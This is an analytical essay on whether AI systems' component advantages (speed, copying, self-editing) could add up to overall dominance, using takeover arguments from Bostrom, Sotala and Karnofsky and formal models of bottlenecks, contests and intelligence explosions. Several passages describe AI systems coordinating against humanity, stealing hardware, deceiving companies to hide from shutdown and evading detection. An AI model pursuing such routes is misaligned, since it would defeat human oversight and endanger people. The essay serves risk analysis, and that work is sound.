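# From component advantages to overall dominance in AI threat arguments

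## The argument from AI advantages to AI takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales defines an AI takeover as a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Debate about takeover concerns whether AI systems would try to seize power and whether they could succeed. Some researchers expect AI systems that pursue goals to seek money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Arguments about whether AI systems could succeed usually start from particular strengths, such as that they work quickly, do not tire and can be copied. Several writers infer from such strengths that AI could defeat all of humanity combined.

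Each such strength is a component advantage, meaning superiority in one ability or resource. A successful takeover requires overall dominance, the power to prevail over all opponents together, however they respond.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the best-known starting point for the argument. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay, he wrote that humanity owes its position on Earth to ingenious brains rather than strong muscles or sharp teeth. His later book of the same name extends the comparison to machines. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise depend on machines that surpassed them in general intelligence. The essay credits brains with complex social organisation and accumulating technical and scientific advances. On that account, humans have power over gorillas as a whole civilisation, and a lone human in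 the forest would not have it. The analogy therefore leaves open how much of that power comes from intelligence itself and how much from the numbers, tools and institutions that intelligence has built up.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the forms of superintelligence

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

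The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 5* (2014) for an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

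These forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each is immediately good at. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact online, which a person working at ten times normal speed would find ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner. But Bostrom holds that the three forms share the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. This claim matters because, if it is true, a lead in one form turns into a lead in all three, given enough time and materials.

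Bostrom expects machines to advance so far partly for physical reasons. Computer components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and a computer can be larger than a brain. His other reasons concern software, which its owner can easily edit and can copy without limit.

### Sotala's list of advantages

Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, gives a fuller inventory in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). It covers both artificial general intelligence and "uploads", hypothetical human minds transferred to computers. Sotala judges each advantage by what it adds to optimisation power, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence. He sees a danger that digital minds, as a group, might gain more optimisation power than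 humanity while having very different goals.

The first advantages come from hardware. A mind on a faster processor can think more in the same time, which matters most when decisions are urgent. Even a 10% speed advantage gives it more than an extra month of thought every year, which Sotala considers enough to outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. If fast digital researchers used their speed to design faster computers, each generation of computers could arrive sooner than the last, until the time needed to physically build them became the limit. Adding parallel processors speeds up only the parts of a task that can be divided, so Sotala expects them to act more like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in a decision.

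A digital mind with access to its own source code could also improve itself by replacing its algorithms with better ones. The gains can be large. Performance on one production planning benchmark rose 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, and Sotala attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 to hardware and 43,000 to algorithms. The mind could also design specialised modules for tasks that humans handle with slow general reasoning, such as a module that perceives the structure of computer code as directly as people see colour. It could remove boredom and fatigue too. For example, an upload could save a copy of itself while rested and motivated, then restore that copy whenever it began to tire. But a mind that can edit its own motives might alter itself to feel successful without achieving anything.

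The cooperative advantages turn one capable mind into a large force. A human worker takes two or three decades to raise and train, while a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware. Copies willing to work for little could take over large parts of the economy and, if they pooled their earnings, control much of its wealth. They might also steal hardware. Sotala estimated that a mind no better at hacking than the best malware authors of the day could run 12,000 copies of itself on other people's computers, assuming machines a hundred times more powerful than those of 2012. Human groups have free riders, who enjoy the benefits of joint effort but leave the work to others. Copies with a single shared goal would have no reason to free-ride, so they would not need to police one another. They might also misunderstand one another less and, once one copy had learned a skill, pass it to all the others.

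The last category is human weakness. People substitute easy questions for hard ones, believe what is socially convenient, and assume other minds work like human ones. A mind without these biases would reason more reliably and could exploit them in its opponents.

Sotala presents these advantages as potential and says it is an open question how far digital minds could realise them. The hardware advantages require hardware to keep improving, and copying requires enough machines to run the copies. Nearly all the others require minds that are easy to understand and modify, which may not be the case if intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. He also considers the objection that corporations and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual. He replies that they can add people in parallel but cannot think faster or redesign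 their members, and that as they grow they lose efficiency and become easier for internal factions to capture.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Sotala lists AI's advantages but doesn't assess how large an overall advantage they would give. Holden Karnofsky did so for the number of copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He accepts the usual argument that a superintelligent system could invent overpowering weapons or manipulate people at will, but argues that AI systems no more capable than people could also win through numbers and resources. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean that humans "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained."

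Karnofsky's calculation takes two figures from a range in a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power needed for AI that could transform the economy. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

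That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, which might bring their number into the billions.

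Karnofsky assumes that a single AI system, arriving around 2036, can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He also assumes that training it takes vastly more computing power than running it, and that whoever owns the computing power uses all of it to run copies. To get from the number of copies to humanity's defeat, he further stipulates that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another to do it. They must also find somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them or by deceiving the companies that run them. He thinks a large enough population would probably manage this, and offers these routes as illustrations.

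### The cost of running the copies

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weakened the assumption that running a trained model takes little computation. Their developers get better answers by using more inference, the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that if a system reaches a given ability through a hundredfold increase in inference instead of more training, the chips that trained it can run only a hundredth as many copies. They could instead run the original number of copies a hundred times more slowly, for the same total work per day. Dividing Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies by a hundred gives 3 million, about the size of the US armed forces by Karnofsky's own comparison.

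Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. Copies would then earn no profit to fund more copies, and governments and safety researchers would have time to study the systems before they spread.

The strength of this objection depends on where developers use inference compute. They can also use it during training, by having a model think for a long time and then training a new model to reach the same conclusions immediately. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way, by learning to predict the results of its own search. An ability that first required a lot of compute then requires little, so much of the objection no longer applies.

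Current prices give some idea of the scale. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, measured about 62 output tokens (word fragments) a second from a leading model of September 2026, at $50 per million tokens. One copy writing nonstop for a year would produce about 2 billion tokens and cost about $98,000. Its successor's price is $40 per million, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the same output would cost about $78,000. At that rate, 300 million copies would cost over $23 trillion a year. The figure is rough because list prices include the seller's margin and the calculation leaves out the cost of the text the model has to read.

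However, AI is usually much cheaper than a person for work it can already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50–100 and that the same job costs $1–10 with GPT-5. The same number of tokens would cost $4–40 at the November 2026 price of Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI also estimated how many workers OpenAI's hardware could replace on such tasks. It started with the roughly 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 produced each day. Converting these to workers based on the speed of human thought gives 80 million, while using the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, which is closer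 to Karnofsky's method, gives only about 100,000. OpenAI's computing power also more than quadrupled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

Forecasts for more capable systems are mostly higher. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" once general AI exists. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Because these estimates differ so much, the running-cost objection seems to me a reason to doubt that a vast population of copies could appear suddenly, but only a weak reason to think one never could.

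### From separate advantages to defeating everyone

In schematic form, the argument is that AI will be better than people at A, B and C, and will therefore be able to defeat everyone combined. The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because a competitor can be better than each of its rivals in every listed respect and still be unable to defeat them all together. Suppose a town has twenty bakeries, each making 100 loaves a day, and a newcomer opens with a better oven. The newcomer bakes faster than any rival, at lower cost and all through the night, but its 300 loaves a day are still only a small share of the town's 2,300. It cannot make many more if the one local mill has no flour to spare. The other bakers can buy the same oven next month, and if the newcomer tries to drive them out, they can persuade the miller to stop selling to it.

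To reach its conclusion, the argument about AI needs further premises:

- The advantages cover everything that a contest for control requires, or can make up for whatever is missing. Otherwise a bottleneck, a necessary step or input that limits the whole, holds the AI back.
- The lead is large enough to outweigh the opponents' combined strength, and not merely the strength of each one.
- The lead holds against equipped humans, who have AI tools and institutions of their own.
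- The lead survives countermoves such as shutdown or confiscation for long enough to be of use.
- The AI systems act as one side.

Participants in the reading group session on decisive strategic advantage, in Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), disagreed about how large a lead would be enough. They discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One commenter thought the requirement too strong, because a project could target a small but critical part of the world, such as its armies, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that theft works only for a team that is better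 at it than everyone else. He thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. Both sides accepted that a sudden, unexpected jump in ability would change their analysis.

Karnofsky's case depends heavily on the premise that AI systems act as one side. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI and so will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power does not help if the AI systems coordinate and share goals that differ from humanity's. The outcome then depends on how the total number and resources of AI systems compare with those of humans. If some AI systems stay on the human side, their numbers and resources count toward the human total instead. Bales lists what cooperation among AI systems would depend on, including whether they have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people, and whether people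 have anything to offer them.

### Three thresholds

"Takeover" can also refer to outcomes that require very different amounts of power. The lowest threshold is catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophic risk here is one that might do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI could reach this level through a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while remaining unremarkable at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. It may not even need superior ability, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

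The second threshold is the disempowerment of humanity, of which Bales distinguishes three senses. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales argues that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without causing all three, and that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to have extreme power, for which the case remains speculative.

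The third is lasting world domination, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum entry notes that this may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack, including attacks by other AI systems.

A set of advantages can be enough for one of these outcomes but not another, and the outcomes cannot be ranked simply by how much advantage they require. Sotala describes companies and governments handing over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. Humanity could lose control this way without a mass killing and without any single system dominating the rest. He also describes weak AI systems that attack early, despite poor odds of success, because each expects a stronger rival to move first. These systems could kill millions of people and still be contained.

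An AI's goals also affect which abilities it needs to take over. In an earlier essay, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argued that where attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one field such as biological warfare might be enough for world domination. An AI that cared about people now alive could not use such a weapon and would need subtler abilities. An AI that did not care about them would still be shut down by a plague that killed the crews of the power stations it depended on, if the AI could neither run those stations nor build its own.

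## How partial advantages combine in formal models

In the bakery example, a better oven helped the newcomer little once the mill had no flour to spare. Computer scientists and economists have exact formulas for limits of this kind, and other formulas cover the opposite case, in which a small advantage grows into a large one. Nobody has reliable numbers to put into these formulas for an AI takeover, but the formulas show which numbers matter and how much the result changes when they do.

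### Bottlenecks and substitution

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 90 for thinking and 10 for laboratory tests. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster finishes the thinking in 0.9 hours but still waits 10 hours for the tests. The project now takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than before. Even instant thinking would make it only 10 times faster. The ten-million-fold speed advantage that Bostrom cites for computer components over neurons would therefore speed up this project little more than a hundredfold advantage would.

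Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with bigger computers take on bigger problems. If 100 processors spend 90% of their time on work they can share, they get through about 90 times as much as one processor would in the same time. Likewise, a fast mind waiting for a laboratory could plan the next test in far more detail or run other projects. How much this helps depends on how far extra thought can replace tests.

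Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for the output Y from two equally weighted inputs, K and L, is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is near zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is very high, either input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(K × L). In the table, both inputs start at one unit and only one increases.

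| Elasticity σ | Output when one input grows 1,000-fold | Output when it grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | 500 | no ceiling |

An elasticity below 1 always puts a ceiling on the result, but the ceiling's height varies greatly. At 0.5, unlimited thinking would only double the result, while at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it might never matter. Pointing out that a takeover has a bottleneck therefore settles little without an estimate of how hard the bottleneck is to work around.

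Bottlenecks seem to have been strong in the economy as a whole. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive.

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti build such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, into a model of the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary draft. Production consists of many tasks, either people or machines can do each one, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.3 in the main version. They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. Total output would grow by a factor of

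(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Cognitive work is estimated at a third of GDP. If it became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, but would more than triple at 0.75.

In Jones and Tonetti's account of the past, spreading machines to new tasks raised productivity more than improving them at old ones. If US businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. With an elasticity of 0.1, they would have lost 57%. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines performed in each year, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The result suggests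 that an AI with an enormous lead in a few abilities may gain less than one with a moderate lead in nearly all of them.

### When one bad step spoils the rest

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In a simple version of the model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the output is all the qualities multiplied together.

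In a model where a job's output is the product of the quality of its ten tasks, a person who does each task at quality 0.9 produces 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. An AI that does nine of the tasks at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.3 produces only 0.27, so it does the job worse than the person despite being better at nine of the ten tasks. If the AI raises the tenth task to 0.9, its output rises to 0.82, more than twice the person's.

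In this model, several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains. Millions of copies of an AI would likewise not make up for a weakness they all share, unless they could check one another's work and catch the errors.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines to the model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and a task's quality rises with the time spent on it. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others. Imas calls this the "focus effect" in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Suppose the worker does ten tasks, and count the quality of each as 1. If machines take over five, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five and reach a quality of 2. That alone multiplies output by 2⁵, or 32. Total output would therefore rise as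 long as the machines did their tasks more than half as well as the worker used to.

An AI that can do most of a job, but not all of it, may greatly strengthen the people who do the rest, and an AI attempting a takeover would face humans equipped in this way. Their advantage lasts only while they still do some necessary task, and it could end abruptly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable, even when the machines improve smoothly. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar result for tasks that teach skills useful in one another. Automating the first few does little for output, because workers keep doing them for practice, and automating the rest does more. If takeover abilities are linked in this way, a system's overall results could look harmless until shortly before its last weakness disappeared.

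### Necessary steps and alternative routes

Suppose a takeover requires five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. All five succeed 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Now suppose instead that any one of five independent routes would be enough, and that each has a 10% chance of success. At least one succeeds 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time, which is not far below the 59% chance of completing all five steps in the first case.

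This is why people who agree about how hard each step is can still disagree about the overall probability. A sceptic tends to list everything an AI would have to get right, and each item lowers the estimate, while someone more worried tends to list everything it could try, and each item raises it. Sotala calls the second view "disjunctive", from the logical term for "or", because success at any one of these attempts would be enough.

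Most takeover stories mix the two structures. Karnofsky's has three necessary conditions (motive, coordination and safety from shutdown), but there are several ways to meet the third. If the first two conditions each have a 90% chance, and any of five 10% routes would satisfy the third, the chance that all three hold is 33%. Adding more routes to safety cannot raise this above 81%, the chance that the first two conditions both hold.

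Independence is a strong assumption, and relaxing it can raise the chance that all five steps succeed and lower the chance that at least one of the five routes does. An AI capable enough to manage the first step is more likely than average to manage the second, so all five steps may succeed more often than 59% of the time, though never more than 90%. If the routes share a weakness, the chance that at least one succeeds falls below 41%. If all five rely on the same secretly rented servers, and the AI has an even chance of keeping them, it falls to about 20%. Copies of one model may also all fail at the same point, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

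When an attack can take any of five independent routes, the defenders have to stop all of them. If they can stop each one 90% of the time, they stop all five only 59% of the time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this to the economy. It argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. In one example, a bad actor uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system. The same AI would add only about 2% to GDP by making software infinitely productive, so its effect on GDP is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

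In weak-link models, an attacker can cause damage by breaking one link, but ruling requires many links to keep working. These models therefore give more reason to doubt lasting world domination than to doubt catastrophe.

Testers could find out which structure a particular threat has by running simulated attacks and blocking one step at a time. If blocking a step stops nearly every attack, that step was necessary. If the attackers switch to another method and succeed almost as often, they had alternative routes.

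### Contests against one rival or many

The calculations above treat the opposition as a fixed obstacle. A contest function instead gives each side's chance of winning from the strengths of both. In the version named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a side with strength x defeats a side with strength y with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r measures how decisive strength is. At r = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and as r increases the stronger side wins more often. A side 1.5 times as strong as its rival wins 60% of the time when r is 1, 84% when it is 4 and 98% when it is 10.

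Those figures are for a single opponent. In the second and third rows of the table, the same AI, with a strength of 1.5, faces ten rivals with a strength of 1 each. Each rival competes for itself in the second row, while in the third they combine into one side with a strength of 10.

| Opposition | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| Ten separate rivals | 13% | 34% | 85% |
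| Ten rivals combined | 13% | 0.05% | almost 0% |

Whether the rivals unite makes no difference to the outcome when strength is not very decisive, but determines it almost entirely when strength is decisive. A decisive contest favours the stronger side, which may be the coalition, so it helps the AI only if its opponents stay divided or are weaker even together. The third row assumes that allies' strengths add up, but real coalitions lose some strength to disagreement and delay.

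Small edges can also accumulate over repeated contests. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round wins a majority of 11 rounds 63% of the time, of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. This model fits activities such as trading, where one loss does little damage and the next round starts afresh. It is a poor fit for a secret plot, where one failure may end the attempt and each additional round therefore lowers the chance of success. If a group of AI systems has to escape notice 100 times, with a 99% chance each time, it succeeds only 37% of the time. The edge in repeated contests may also shrink as opponents learn from their defeats.

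The exponent r is easy to estimate from records of past contests between sides of known strength. A side 1.5 times as strong as its opponent should win about 12 of 20 contests if r is 1, 17 if r is 4, and nearly all if r is 10. Military analysts can also use Lanchester's laws to calculate the course of a battle from the rate at which each side destroys the other. No comparable record of past contests exists for a struggle over control of a whole society, and even "strength" has no agreed unit there.

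### When gains produce further gains

An AI's advantage might also grow by itself, if AI systems can do the research that improves AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation to work out when this would lead to explosive growth:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort and θ sets the scale. The exponent φ is above 1 if each further percentage improvement becomes easier to find as algorithms get better, and below 1 if it becomes harder. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel.

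Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so F grows in step with A. If researchers are the only input to research, each doubling of A takes less time than the last when φ + λ is greater than 1, and more time when it is less than 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. With φ = 0 and the same λ, the first three doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months.

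AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) matters here too. If extra researchers can easily replace computing power (σ above 1), the condition stays the same. At σ = 1, researchers count only in proportion to their weight in the process. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, the sum in the first example falls from 1.2 to 0.67, and progress slows. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause explosive growth.

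Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they measured how far the companies shifted from staff to chips. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would all but rule out an explosion.

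Neither figure deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers, lacking better data, assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They note that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it treats the number of large experiments as almost constant.

An elasticity that holds for small changes today may also be a poor guide to millionfold changes. The Alignment Forum page for *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes a thought experiment about AI companies whose only computing power is a man with an abacus. With a low elasticity, the formula implies that giving these companies modern chips would speed up their research only about fourfold, which is absurd. (With equal weights, an elasticity of two-thirds gives exactly this ceiling.) *Modeling a constant-compute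 automated AI R&D process* offers a different equation, but nobody can yet measure its most important unknown.

Experiments could do more than company accounts to settle the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and separating the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms. The most direct evidence would come from a laboratory that let AI systems do the research with a fixed stock of chips. If each doubling of algorithm quality took less time than the last, the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. A single early speed-up would not show this, because later doublings could still be slow.

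### How fast the feedback could run

AI could speed up its own development by improving algorithms, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each of these feedback loops alone could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Even a self-sustaining loop has limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress with computing power held constant. It finds that progress over a year could easily average more than 3 times the recent pace and might average more than 10 times that pace. A 30-fold speed-up would take a major new paradigm.

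Economists have applied the same reasoning to the whole economy, with very different results. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces ideas, and ideas make more automation possible. Growth explodes if their measure of this feedback exceeds 1. If machines improve as they have across US private business, the measure is 0.95, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, the measure is 2.06, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Even then, the last weak links delay the explosion until about 40 years after the simulation starts in 2020.

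In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), explosive growth arrives after only six years. The simulation follows recent trends in AI progress and assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. But both of these models allow for weak links, and much of the gap between them comes from different assumptions about how quickly AI will remove those links.

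History is a weak guide to how fast automation will spread if AI can learn new tasks faster than earlier machines did. Rapid automation may also add little to GDP at first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that when tasks depend on one another, the last ones to be automated are worth far more than the early ones. The share of tasks automated each year would therefore show which model fits better sooner than GDP would. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up research at the leading companies are also relevant evidence.

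Acceleration matters in a contest between rivals because a given lead time confers a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose a follower makes the same progress as the leader, six months later. If algorithm quality doubles every 12 months, the leader's algorithms are 1.4 times as good as the follower's, but if it doubles every month, they are 64 times as good. The gap narrows if progress slows, and followers can shorten the delay by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

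## Comparative advantage and what it guarantees

AI systems and people could trade with each other, though contest models treat them as rivals. Some economists expect people to prosper alongside AI that is better than them at everything, because AI systems or their owners would still gain by buying human work. If these economists are right, even a very capable AI might have little reason to fight.

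The reasoning goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them needs less labor to make every good. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 units of code or 100 units of care in an hour, and a person can produce 1 unit of either. The AI has an absolute advantage in both because it produces more of each in the same time. But the AI gives up 10 units of code for each unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only 1. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care, meaning that they give up less of other goods to produce it.

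Both sides gain at any exchange rate between 1 and 10 units of code per unit of care. At a rate of 5, the person receives 5 units of code for an hour of care work, but could have written only 1 unit in that time. The AI gives 5 units of code for care that it would have had to forgo 10 units to produce itself. Supply and demand determine the rate. If the AI wants more care than people can supply, it has to produce the rest itself, and the rate rises to 10. If there are more people than the care work requires, some of them have to write code, and the rate falls to 1.

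### A wage too low to live on

Ricardo's result shows who should do which job. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the result implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

In the example, nobody will pay a person more than 10 units of code for an hour of care, because the AI can provide the same care by forgoing 10 units. Suppose the energy that sustains a person for an hour of work, including the energy that goes into their food, could instead run the AI for 0.02 hours. The AI could write 20 units of code in that time, so its owner will pay up to 20 units for the energy. The person earns at most 10, so they cannot afford the energy and starve, even though they still have a comparative advantage in care.

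Further progress in AI changes both numbers. The table assumes that an hour of AI work always takes the same amount of energy.

| What the AI can produce in an hour | Most a person can earn in an hour | Cost of the person's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 code or 100 care | 10 code | 20 code |
| 10,000 code or 100 care | 100 code | 200 code |
| 10,000 code or 1,000 care | 10 code | 200 code |
| 1,000 code or 25 care | 40 code | 20 code |

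The person can afford to live only in the last row. There the AI needs 0.04 hours to produce a unit of care, and the person's energy would run it for less time than that. So when people and AI compete for the same scarce resource, people's survival depends on absolute advantage, meaning how much each side can produce with that resource.

Matthew Barnett made a broader version of this argument for Epoch AI in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He used a standard formula for economic output, in which a wage equals what one more worker adds, and counted AI that can do any job as additional labour. Under this formula, if the labour force grows a thousandfold while the stock of machines, buildings and land stays the same, and the owners of that stock receive a third of all income, wages fall to a tenth of their previous level. Better technology raises wages, but Barnett expected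 technological progress to reach its limits eventually. He put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. His forecast covers only wages, and he was optimistic that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare payments and charity.

The usual precedent is horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived. Yet their number in Europe has fallen by about 90% since 1890, according to Our World in Data. The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, attributes the decline to competition for scarce resources. Feed became cheaper, but horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, and both had become more valuable for other purposes.

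People might also lose access to the tools that make their work productive. Suppose a carer with a car can visit ten patients a day, and a carer on foot can visit two. If a robot could visit forty with the same car, its owner could pay more to rent the car than the human carer could earn with it. Building more cars would not help as long as robots could make better use of each new one. People would then earn only what they could produce without tools. This would happen only if AI could use nearly every kind of machine more productively than people, which would require good robots as well as good software.

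### The case for well-paid human work

Smith is still optimistic about jobs. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but says good jobs could survive if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. His main candidate is computing power, which AI needs and people do not. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise treats computing power as the limit on AI and time as the limit on people.

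In one of Smith's examples, a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job.

Scarce chips also change the code and care example, because extra energy produces no extra code if every chip is already running around the clock. The energy that sustains a person then costs only as much as generating it, which might be 2 units of code, so a carer who earns 5 can live well. Smith thinks computing power may well stay scarcer than energy. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive.

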